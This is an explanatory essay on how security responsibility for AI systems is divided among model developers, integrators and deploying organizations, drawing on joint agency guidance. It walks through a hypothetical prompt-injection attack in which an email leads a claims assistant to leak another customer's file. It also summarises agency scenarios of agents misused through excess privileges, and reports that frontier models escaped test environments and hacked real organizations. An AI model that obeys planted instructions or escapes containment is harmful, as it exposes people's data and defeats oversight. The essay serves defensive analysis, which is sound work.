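# Who is responsible for the security of an AI system: the provider or the organization that deploys it

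## The parties in an AI supply chain and the guidance addressed to them

Most organizations that use AI run systems built at least partly by other companies. One company trains the model, another may host it, a software firm writes the product around it, and the customer connects that product to its own records and staff. When an attacker gets through, it is often unclear which of these companies should have prevented the attack and which should answer for the damage. National cybersecurity agencies, which advise companies and public offices on defending their computer systems, have published joint advice on AI security since November 2023. They wrote some of it for suppliers and some for customers, and they do not always assign a given duty to the same party.

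### Five parties

The simplest picture of an AI system has two parties. In NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the first of the joint documents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners describe a provider, who develops, deploys and maintains the system, and a user, who gives it inputs and receives its outputs. They add at once that this picture fits fewer and fewer cases, because providers now build other companies' software, data, models and remote services into their own systems. Five parties are enough to describe most of the resulting chains:

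- The *model developer* trains an AI model or substantially modifies one.
- The *API provider* runs a model on its own servers and lets other companies send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. It is often the model developer, but cloud companies also host models that others trained.
- The *integrator* builds a product or service around a model that someone else made.
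- The *deploying organization* puts the system to work in its own operations. Some agencies call it the operator.
- The *end user* gives the system inputs and receives its outputs.

Real supply chains can include more parties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a report on a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026, also mentions resellers and managed service providers, which run computer systems on a customer's behalf.

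One company can fill several of these roles. A company that trains a model, sells access to it and offers its own chat product is the developer, the API provider and the integrator. If its support staff use the chat product, it is also a deploying organization. A bank that downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and builds a tool for its own staff is both the integrator and the deploying organization, and the chain has no API provider. If the bank substantially retrains the model, it also becomes a developer.

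The NCSC and its partners define a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A retailer that commissions a shopping assistant and offers it under its own brand fits this definition even if it trained no model and wrote no code. The agencies also count a provider as a user if it incorporates someone else's AI component. A software firm that buys API access to a model and builds it into a product is therefore a user of that model and a provider to its own customers.

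### A claims assistant that discloses a customer's file

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to answer claims it receives by email. The assistant reads each email, looks up policy records through a software tool and sends a reply. A software firm built the assistant on a model that one company trained and another hosts. The software firm is the integrator, the insurer is the deploying organization, and the customers who write in are the end users.

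An attacker emails the claims address. Most of the email is an ordinary question about a claim, but in one paragraph the attacker tells the assistant to open another policyholder's file, by name, and copy the contents into its answer. The assistant's software puts the whole email into the model's input, next to the insurer's own instructions. The model then generates a request to the look-up tool for the named policyholder. The tool has permission to open any file, so it returns the record. The model writes the record into the reply, and the assistant sends it to the attacker, who did not have to steal a password or break into a server.

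This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model treats text it reads, such as an email, as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. Training makes the model more likely to act on the right parts, but no fixed rule separates the instructions from the material.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies described a similar attack in their 2026 guidance on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with limited human intervention. In their example, malicious instructions in a phishing email lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. They also describe the *confused deputy* pattern, in which a person with few privileges gets a trusted program with many privileges to do what that person could not do directly. The insurer's loss depends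 on this pattern, because the attacker needed the assistant's access to open the policyholder's file.

Another of their scenarios is closer to the insurer's business. An organization runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and because the agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker gets in through a component rather than an email, but in both cases the damage depends on how much the agent is allowed to access.

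### The safeguards and who controls each

Five kinds of safeguard could have stopped the disclosure or limited its consequences.

| Safeguard | Effect in the insurer's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model robustness | The model treats the planted paragraph as part of a letter and requests no look-up | The model developer, through training; everyone else can only choose a different model |
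| Filtering | A filter catches the instruction on its way in, or the other customer's details on their way out | The API provider on its servers, the software firm in the application, the insurer at its mail gateway |
| Limits on data access | The tool opens only the file of the customer whose claim is at hand | The software firm, which writes the tool, and the insurer, which sets permissions in its database |
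| Logging | A record of the look-up reveals the disclosure and helps to prevent another | The API provider for requests to the model, the software firm for tool use, the insurer for its database and mail |
| Human approval | A claims handler sees the wrong customer's details in the draft and holds it back | The software firm, which builds the approval step, and the insurer, which switches it on and staffs it |

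Robustness and filtering both lower the odds that an attack succeeds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend training agents on adversarial examples (inputs built to mislead them) and filtering all inputs for injected instructions. They claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. An attacker can still reword an email until one version gets through.

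A limit on data access, by contrast, holds even when the model acts on the planted paragraph, because the tool rejects the request. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request instead of once at start-up. The insurer's system therefore has to identify whose claim it is handling, and it cannot rely on the sender's address, which is easy to forge. The software firm and the insurer also have to cooperate. If the tool signs in to the insurer's database under one account for all customers, the database cannot identify which customer a request concerns, so the insurer cannot apply the limit there by itself.

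Logging would not have stopped the first disclosure. Ordinary logs might not have revealed it either, because the look-up came from an approved program using its own account, and the agencies warn that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit records that appear legitimate. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in the NIST workshop likewise found that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. Investigators would need a record of both the model's input and the tool request that followed. Such a record contains customers' correspondence, and the NCSC and its partners advise organizations to protect logs as sensitive data.

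Human approval is the easiest of the five to understand and probably the most time-consuming, since a handler who checks every reply loses part of the time the assistant saved. The insurer could require approval only for replies that contain personal data. The Australian centre and its partners advise that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

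End users control none of these safeguards. The policyholder whose file went out may never have written to the assistant at all.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A company can be "responsible" for the disclosure in several senses. *Responsibility for a task* lies with whoever does the work, so the software firm's programmers are responsible for restricting the look-up tool if that is their job. *Accountability for a result* lies with whoever has to answer for the outcome. The insurer's head of claims may be accountable for the confidentiality of customer files without working on the software. *Legal liability* is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce, such as paying damages or a fine, and it arises from statute, contract or the general law on negligence. An insurer can hand email filtering to a supplier and still have to answer to its customers when the filter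 fails. A court might then make either company pay, or both.

The agencies do not always keep to these distinctions. In 2023 they wrote that providers should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain, but responsibility for outcomes is accountability in the sense used here. In 2026 they advised organizations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents in their policies. A company's policy can name the manager who answers for a risk internally, but it cannot determine what the company legally owes an injured customer.

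The *shared responsibility model*, a table that marks each security task as the supplier's or the customer's, became common with cloud computing, in which companies rent computing capacity and software over the internet. The supplier usually secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer protects its data and decides who may log in. The exact division depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, while a customer that rents finished email software leaves updates to the supplier but still manages its own user accounts.

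Such a table allocates tasks, and it has legal force only to the extent that a contract gives it any. It also assumes two parties, whereas four companies are behind the insurer's assistant. In 2023 the NCSC and its partners came closest to recommending such a table when they asked providers to tell users clearly which aspects of security the users are responsible for. Under that advice, the software firm should give the insurer such a statement, and the API provider should give one to the software firm, but nobody is required to compare the two.

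### The joint documents since 2023

The documents below are all voluntary guidance. A company breaks no law merely by ignoring them, although separate laws may require some of the same measures. Most of the agencies that wrote them belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

- November 2023, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work, and CISA counts 23 organizations that co-sealed it, which means that they put their names to it. The main readers are providers of AI systems.
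- 23 January 2024, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. The Australian centre led, with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden. CISA (2024) describes it as primarily for users of AI systems and refers developers to the 2023 guidelines.
- 15 April 2024, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it with CISA, the FBI and the other four countries' centres. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), it is for organizations that deploy and operate AI systems developed elsewhere.
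- 14 January 2025, *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA (2025) released these procedures for sharing security information among government, industry and international partners. The readers are AI providers, developers and adopters.
- 22 May 2025, *AI Data Security*. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and international partners wrote it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to the defence industry, federal agencies, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure.
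- 16 October 2025, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the original, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US joined it for an expanded version in March 2026. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* gives the readers as organizations that deploy or develop AI, which can draw on it when they question vendors.
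- 3 December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the computer systems that run physical plant. CISA and the FBI issued it with the other four countries' centres and agencies from Germany and the Netherlands. Beard (2025), in *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*, identifies the readers as owners and operators of critical infrastructure.
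- 1 May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA (2026) lists itself, the NSA and the other four countries' centres as its authors. The readers are organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.
- 27 May 2026, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and UK centres wrote it for security teams, and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* notes that it includes questions to put to AI vendors.
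- 22 June 2026, a statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies on the hacking abilities of new models, which Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) covered. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) describes it as an appeal to senior decision-makers to strengthen their defences.
- October 2026, *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies meter and bill their services. As ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reported, the Canadian centre published it with CISA and the other three countries' centres for organizations that buy such services.
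- 16 October 2026, ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models. NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote them for developers of the most advanced models, after a summer in which, as Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, recounts, several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The agencies write "super intelligence" where earlier documents have "artificial intelligence"; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the change to an executive order.

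These documents disagree partly because they address different readers. Agencies that write for customers list what customers can do. If they leave out the model developer, that does not mean the developer has no responsibility. The six agencies that issued the agent guidance of 1 May 2026 wrote some sections mainly for developers and vendors and others for vendors and operators. The documents that several countries issued together later that year were for organizations that use AI or must defend themselves against it. A September 2026 advisory on rivals who copy American models and the October practices were for AI companies, and only US agencies issued them.

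## The case that providers own security outcomes by default

In their 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners say that whoever supplies an AI component should take responsibility for the security of the people and companies that use it further down the supply chain. The customer takes on only the risks that the supplier could not mitigate, and the supplier has to tell the customer about those risks.

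### The argument in the 2023 guidelines

The argument begins with a claim by the NCSC and its partners that users typically lack the visibility or the expertise to understand, evaluate or deal with the risks of the systems they use. A user can have expertise without visibility, or visibility without expertise. A software firm that reaches a model through an API may have skilled security engineers, but they cannot inspect the training data, the parameters or the filters on the API provider's servers. They can only try inputs and observe the outputs. An insurer that downloads an open-weight model has the parameters, but it probably employs nobody who could test how the model reacts to an instruction hidden in a letter.

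The agencies also count as users any companies that build outside components into their products. A software firm with a thousand engineers therefore has the same claim on its model supplier as an individual customer has on the firm.

The agencies infer from this shortage that, since users cannot judge the component, its provider should take responsibility for what happens to them. They base this duty on the *secure by design* principles, under which software makers build security in and take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. The users' inability to judge the component would not be enough to justify the duty, because they could also hire a consultant, buy insurance or go without.

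The provider should build security controls into its models and systems where possible and make the most secure setting the default. If it cannot mitigate a risk, it should tell users about the risk they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

The word "typically" allows exceptions, such as a large bank whose AI laboratory understands a small supplier's product better than the supplier does. A more serious limit is that customers lack information only about the component. The insurer can see its own records, database permissions and staff, but the model developer cannot. The argument is therefore strong for flaws inside a component and weaker for problems that arise after a customer connects it to other things.

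### A duty at each link

The software firm behind the insurer's claims assistant is both a provider to the insurer and a user of the model under the agencies' definition of a provider, which resembles the one in EU law. The firm can therefore expect warnings and advice from the model developer, and it owes both to the insurer.

The insurer can take its complaint about the disclosure to both companies. The software firm cannot answer it by blaming the model, because the firm had its own duty to control what the model could do. The model developer is also responsible, even if it dealt only with the software firm, because the NCSC and its partners extend the developer's responsibility to "users further down the supply chain". The agencies do not explain how the two companies should divide responsibility if both fell short.

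Claire W's *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, written on the NCSC's behalf, explains that the agencies wrote mainly for providers that use hosted models or external APIs, rather than for companies that train models. Most of those providers are integrators. Commentary at the time tended to blur this distinction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* read the agencies as asking AI developers to take primary responsibility instead of pushing it down to users. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines* likewise said that developers should assume accountability for downstream results. Both summaries are fair if "developer" includes the firm that builds an application, but a reader who takes the word to mean only the company that trained the model will miss the main audience.

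The definition of a provider covers whoever markets an AI *system*, but the responsibility rule applies to providers of AI *components*. A company that only publishes a trained model has arguably supplied a component without marketing a system. The agencies' reasoning about visibility covers such a company, but a literal reading of the definition could exclude it.

### What providers owe customers, and what integrators owe themselves

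The NCSC and its partners address their whole text to "you" and do not sort the duties by type of company. Several of them are duties toward customers:

- *Safe settings.* Ideally the most secure setting is the only one. Where customers need a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats". The provider should explain riskier capabilities and leave them off until a user opts in.
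- *Audit logs at no extra charge.* Customers need them to investigate an incident. If a supplier sells logs only with its expensive plan, customers on the cheap plan may never learn what an attacker took.
- *Versioned interfaces.* A change to a model, its data or its prompts can change how a system behaves. The provider should treat a major update as a new version, offer a preview of it, and let customers go on calling the version they have tested until they are ready to move.
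- *Testing before release.* This includes *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The provider should then tell users about known limitations and likely failures.
- *A statement of the customer's part.* The provider should state clearly which aspects of security its users are responsible for, which uses it prohibits, and how it may use or store their data.
- *A way to report flaws.* The provider should allow security researchers to look for vulnerabilities and report them, and it should act quickly on what they find.

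Two of these duties can conflict. The agencies want automatic updates by default, which is sensible for an ordinary security patch, but they also want customers to be able to examine a new model before relying on it. A software firm may have spent weeks testing its filters against one version of a model, and an overnight replacement could undo that work even if the new version is better on average. Versioned interfaces are the compromise, although any old version an API provider keeps running will still have its weaknesses.

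An integrator has further duties that concern its suppliers and its own design. Before it builds on another company's model, it should carry out due diligence on that company's security. It should hold the supplier to the standards it applies to other software, and for mission-critical systems it should be ready to switch to an alternative if the supplier stops meeting them. It should control what data goes to an outside API, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. And it should restrict what the model can trigger, if necessary with safeguards that involve no AI at all. (The agencies have separate advice for imported model files, which they want integrators to treat as untrusted code.)

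The duty of due diligence is hard to reconcile with the premise that integrators cannot see enough to judge a component. A software firm can ask a model developer about access to its servers, its model testing and its past incidents. Good answers suggest that someone is less likely to steal or tamper with the model, but they are little help in judging whether it will obey an instruction in an email. Being ready to switch models is also difficult, since two models can respond differently to the same prompt and the firm would have to test its product on both. But the firm can restrict a model's actions with ordinary code and without understanding the model, which is probably why this duty matters most in the insurer's case.

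### Secure by Design

The responsibility rule is older than the AI guidelines. It comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, advice on software in general that CISA issued with nine other agencies, including the NCSC, on 13 April 2023. The agencies wanted companies to make security part of product development. CISA tied the advice to the new US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which said that end users bear too great a burden for reducing cyber risks. The strategy proposed shifting that burden from individuals, small businesses, local governments and infrastructure operators to the organizations "most capable and best positioned to reduce risks for all of us" (quoted in Security MEA's *Secure by Design*).

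An expanded edition followed in October 2023. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies update secure by design principles and guidance* reported 17 partners and eight newly endorsing agencies. The AI guidelines, published the next month, cite that edition and include its three principles: ownership of customers' security outcomes, "radical transparency and accountability", and leadership that makes security a business priority.

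When CISA started its series of Secure by Design alerts, it noted that discussion of an intrusion usually centres on what the victim could have done better, and it proposed looking at the vendor's decisions instead. For the insurer's assistant, that means asking why the look-up tool could open every policyholder's file before asking why no claims handler noticed.

CISA has also compared the programme to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts, crumple zones and stronger frames saved more lives than any response after a crash. The comparison works because a manufacturer changes a design once and every buyer benefits.

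### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out the economics behind this comparison in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. He proposed placing the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party will pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. Their test is close to the agencies' reasoning about visibility and expertise, since a party has to see a risk before it can make that comparison.

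Suppose 200 insurers use the same claims assistant, and each can expect to lose $10,000 through disclosures over the product's life, for a total of $2 million. Each insurer could build its own check on the assistant's look-up tool for $20,000, or the software firm could rewrite the tool for everyone for $300,000. If the insurers bear the losses, none of them will build the check, because it costs twice what it saves. The firm also has no direct reason to spend $300,000 to prevent other companies' losses, so the flaw stays. If the firm has to bear the losses, it will spend the $300,000 to avoid losing $2 million.

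The same reasoning can put responsibility on the customer. Suppose one insurer mistakenly gives the assistant's account access to its payroll records. An administrator there can correct this in an hour, whereas the software firm would have to examine 200 databases to find it. The argument supports holding the provider responsible for flaws that many customers share, and each customer responsible for its own mistakes.

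Another difficulty is that the agencies' guidance is voluntary. In Calabresi's scheme, the cheapest avoider acts because it would otherwise have to pay. The agencies chose a similar party, but their guidance doesn't make that party pay if it fails to act. The software firm in the example would only be advised to spend $300,000 for the benefit of others. It might still do so to keep its customers or its reputation. The history of Secure by Design offers some evidence of how often suppliers do this without being made to.

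### Secure by Design since 2023

In May 2024 CISA launched the public *Secure by Design Pledge*, in which software manufacturers promise a good-faith effort toward a list of goals over one year. The pledge has no legal force, and if a company makes no measurable progress on a goal, CISA only encourages it to report what it tried. That October, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Secure By Design* (2024) drew on a subcommittee's study of the economic obstacles to secure-by-design principles for both buyers and sellers.

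Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the programme, left CISA in April 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's future was in doubt. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches were evolving but that it remained firmly committed to the principles.

CISA repeated the principles in August 2026, in a review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), the agency found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to "stubborn" types, which have been on a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common weaknesses would have counted as unforgivable by a 2007 standard. CISA concluded that producers should own security outcomes for customers,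 eliminate whole classes of flaw and publish plans for those that remain.

In the same review, CISA calls software security "a shared responsibility". It expects buyers to demand better products by making security a condition of contract and asking vendors which classes of flaw they have eliminated. The two positions are compatible if the buyer's share is to apply pressure and the producer's is to fix the product. Yet CISA also concedes that consumers and small businesses still carry a disproportionate part of the burden. These buyers have the least bargaining power, and a small insurer, for example, cannot expect to dictate terms to a large model developer.

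The NCSC has continued to work with CISA on advice to suppliers. In July 2026 they issued guidance with the NSA and Japanese and Dutch partners on how software makers should receive vulnerability reports. CISA's Chris Butera said these practices support Secure by Design (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). At the launch of the AI guidelines, Claire W wrote that the NCSC and CISA would review them regularly.

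Voluntary pledges seem to have achieved less than their backers hoped. Help Net Security points out that CISA does not explain why years of pledges have underdelivered, and offers no answer to vendors who resist "owning security outcomes" because the phrase hints at legal liability. Zabierek and Lord (2026), the programme's former leaders, write in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety, much as in the software firm's example. They still place responsibility on the makers of software, as the party best placed to prevent harm. The evidence that the pledges underdelivered is indirect, because the persistence of a type of flaw shows that many products remain insecure but not how much worse they would have been without the pledge.

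CISA's figures concern ordinary software and apply only partly to AI. A company can remove a whole class of memory errors, at great expense, by rewriting its code in a language that does not permit them. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and training and filters only make it less likely to succeed. But CISA's list of recurring weaknesses also includes broken access control, which is the flaw in a look-up tool that opens any policyholder's file on request. That tool was ordinary software, and it was the part of the insurer's system that most needed fixing.

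### Preventing, paying or warning

"Take responsibility" can mean preventing harm, paying for it or warning of it. In their text, the NCSC and its partners ask providers to prevent harm, or to warn of it if they can't prevent it. They do not ask providers to compensate anyone.

The 2023 US strategy called for a law that would stop software providers from disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted when comparing it with the AI guidelines. The firm also said the guidelines could gain legal weight indirectly, because many US laws require "reasonable" security without defining it and a regulator could use the guidelines as a baseline. Even then, the provider would be answering for breaking the law, and the guidelines would serve as evidence of what it should have done.

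The agencies ask providers for controls "where possible" and for a warning where they cannot mitigate a risk. Many cases fall in between, because the provider could reduce the risk further but only by making a sacrifice, such as slowing the product or withdrawing a capability. The agencies do not say how far a provider should go before it may call a risk unavoidable. If the provider makes that judgement alone, it can turn a duty to prevent into a duty to warn whenever prevention is burdensome. Calabresi's test would at least supply a standard, under which the provider should keep reducing the risk as long as each further dollar it spends saves its customers more than a dollar of harm.

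Warnings are also in tension with the argument's premise that users cannot evaluate a component's risks, because the fallback is to inform users of those risks and treat them as having accepted them. A specific warning can partly address this problem. For example, a model developer might report that its model obeyed planted instructions in three of every hundred tests, and advise against giving it a tool that opens more than one customer's records. A software firm could act on that warning without special knowledge of models, but it could not act on a notice that AI systems may behave unexpectedly.

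Even by the agencies' account, once a provider has taken the available precautions and given a proper warning, the user bears the risk that remains (the *residual risk*). Provider ownership is therefore a starting position. The provider must show what it did and what it disclosed, but it is not responsible for every outcome.

### Uses a provider did not foresee

A model developer might object that it sells a general tool. Customers use the same model to answer claims, draft contracts and control machinery, and the developer cannot know that a software firm will connect it to a table of policyholders. Holding the developer responsible for every outcome would punish it for other companies' designs.

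The agencies do not answer this objection directly, but several of their recommendations are relevant to it. The NCSC and its partners ask providers to consider what happens to users and organizations if a component behaves unexpectedly. This requires a provider to think about types of failure, but not to predict each customer's product. The provider can also narrow the range of uses by documenting the intended scope, prohibiting some applications, suggesting alternatives and requiring an opt-in for riskier capabilities. After release, it should monitor how the system behaves, so that it can learn of uses it had not expected.

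The most useful reply is that the definition of a provider covers every supplier in the chain, so the supplier closest to a use always has a share of the duty. The developer may never have heard of the insurer, but the software firm wrote the look-up tool and knew what it would give access to.

The strength of this objection depends on how general the danger is. Prompt injection threatens the many products in which a model reads text from strangers and operates a tool. A developer that sells a model for use with tools can foresee this without knowing its customers, so the objection does not excuse it from testing for the attack and warning about it. The objection is stronger when the harm arises from an unusual combination, such as a customer connecting two approved tools so that one can unlock the other. A warning that covered every such combination would be too long for anyone to use.

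### The insurer's assistant under this rule

The model developer should have trained the model to resist planted instructions and tested how often it still follows them. It should have told the software firm the result and advised the firm to limit the model's tools. If the developer did all this, the disclosure is not its failure, even though its model wrote the request for the file. The API provider should have turned on any filters it has by default and kept request logs that customers could read at no extra charge.

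Most of the responsibility falls on the software firm. Its programmers could have restricted the tool to the file for the current claim, so the firm cannot treat the disclosure as a risk it could not mitigate, and warning the insurer would not have been enough. If the restriction required the insurer's help to identify who was writing, the firm should have said so in its statement of the customer's responsibilities. It could also have turned on the human approval step by default, at least for replies that contain personal data, so that the insurer would have to make a deliberate choice to turn it off.

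Whether the insurer is also a provider depends on whose name the assistant carries. If the insurer commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own name, it is also a provider and has duties to the people who write in. If it subscribed to a finished product under the software firm's brand, it is more plausibly a user. Many companies put their own name on their customer service, so a rule that seems to relieve deploying organizations of responsibility will often treat them as providers.

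The policyholder whose file was leaked gets the least protection under this scheme. The NCSC and its partners want providers to treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could leak confidential information, and to consider effects on wider society when they assess threats. But the duties to inform and advise are owed to users, and she may never have used the assistant. The attacker was the end user in this incident, having given the system its input and received its output.

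## The case that deploying organizations own the risk of what they run

The case for deployer ownership is that the deploying organization decides whether to run the system, limits what the system can do, and answers for the result. The argument for provider ownership rests on what customers cannot see inside a component, but suppliers cannot see inside their customers' organizations either. The model developer does not know which of the insurer's records are sensitive, which accounts the assistant uses, or how many claims handlers check its replies. Suppliers can still be at fault for defects, but they do not decide how much risk the organization takes on.

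### What the deploying organization knows and controls

A model developer can measure how often its model follows a planted instruction. But the resulting harm depends on the records and tools the model can access, which vary by customer. The same assistant might answer questions about parking permits in one office and about injuries in another.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of an industrial operator considering an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator requires that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth and that false alarms be rare enough not to wear out the staff. A model developer could not set either requirement without knowing the plant.

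The deploying organization also decides which records the system may open and which actions it may take. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, says that the privileges organizations assign to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

Restricting an assistant's privileges limits what an attacker can reach, however often the attack works. Suppose a planted instruction works in 3 of every 100 emails, and an attacker keeps rewording it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 95% for 100 emails. If the developer cuts the success rate tenfold, the attacker needs about 1,000 emails for the same chance. If the insurer has 400,000 policyholders, of whom 6,000 have an open claim, and it restricts the assistant's database account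 to the open claims, the other 394,000 files are out of reach at either success rate. The insurer can make this change without knowing anything about the model. The developer's improvement is worth more than the calculation suggests, because somebody might notice the attacker well before the thousandth email, but it doesn't eliminate the risk to any file.

Once the system is running, the organization can see what people use it for. The agencies advise operators to compare an agent's objectives with an approved baseline and to watch for unusual patterns, which requires knowing what is usual. An API provider might notice a sudden rise in look-ups from one insurer, but it could not easily tell whether the cause was an attack or claims after a hailstorm.

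The deploying organization can also switch the system off. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA and partners, 2024) advises deployers to have a way to cut all inbound connections to their models in a major incident. An API provider can cut off a customer too, but it does not know what will stop working as a result. CISA and its partners want operators of industrial plants to have a failsafe that returns a process to conventional automation or manual control, and only the operator can build and rehearse it.

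Finally, the organization chose to use AI and receives the benefit. The agencies' agent guidance suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. No supplier can take that precaution for its customer, and few would have a reason to suggest it. Only the insurer knows both what it saves by automating replies and what a disclosure would cost it. Calabresi's test therefore gives a different answer here than it gave for a flaw in shared software.

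### The readers of the agent guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide their advice on agents into four parts, and they name the readers of each.

| Part | Main readers | Other readers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Vendors and operators, when they look for agents to buy | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; build in points where a person can interrupt it |
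| Development | Developers and vendors | Operators, when they choose agents | Test agents against attacks; log their actions by default; make it possible to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Developers, to make sure their products allow these measures | Analyse the threats; begin with little access and autonomy; isolate high-risk agents |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Developers, for the same reason | Monitor all operations; keep privileges to the minimum for the task; require approval of high-impact actions |

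The agencies do not define these three kinds of reader. An operator is evidently the deploying organization. "Developer" seems to cover both the company that trains a model and the integrator that builds an agent around it, since the advice to developers ranges from adversarial training to handling agents' keys. In the insurer's case, the software firm is a developer and probably also the vendor.

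Under more than one part of the guidance, privileges should be limited. Developers should build agents whose permissions an organization can restrict to approved tasks, and vendors and operators should then restrict them. This spreads responsibility more widely than the argument that deployers alone own the risk. No part of the guidance is mainly for operators alone, and an operator cannot apply a restriction that the product does not support.

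Even so, the agencies wrote much of the guidance for readers deciding whether to adopt an agent. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the risks in the guidance as ones that agents introduce for the organizations deploying them. The agencies strongly recommend that each organization fit these risks into its existing security model and risk tolerance, which no vendor can do for it.

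### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risk mainly with an organization that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, gains all of that agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alarm.

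The supplier of the compromised tool and the developer of the agent that acted on the attacker's requests might also have prevented this, but the agencies say little about either. They attribute the scale of the damage to excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls, and the organization itself had granted the privileges. If it had allowed the agent only to draft approvals and required a member of staff to release each payment, the attacker would have obtained only false drafts.

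Their shorter examples follow the same pattern. A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking. An email assistant can write to any inbox. An agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system, and when an insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", it does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion regardless of who asks. Updating software on the company's devices does not require permission to delete security logs.

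The agencies chose these invented cases to explain the danger of excess privilege, so the cases are not evidence of how often real losses begin that way. Another of their scenarios starts instead with a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents. The agents keep handing ambiguous subtasks to each other until resources run short and some of them start producing false outputs. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. A customer that bought the system as a finished product could hardly have found the flaw beforehand.

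An organization also can't always choose how much access to grant. It may have to give a product full control of a mailbox to install it, because the product has no narrower setting. The agencies observe that organizations often grant permissions too broadly "during design", but the integrator has already designed a finished product by the time the customer installs it. The customer is still responsible for accepting the permissions, but the integrator is responsible for not offering narrower ones.

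### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

If an agent's privileges determine its risk, the simplest way to limit the risk is to withhold privileges. The agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Each organization has to decide for itself which tasks qualify. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether anyone can reverse them. The name of a task is a poor guide. For example, sorting support tickets is routine clerical work, but an agent that retrieves account information to do it is handling sensitive data.

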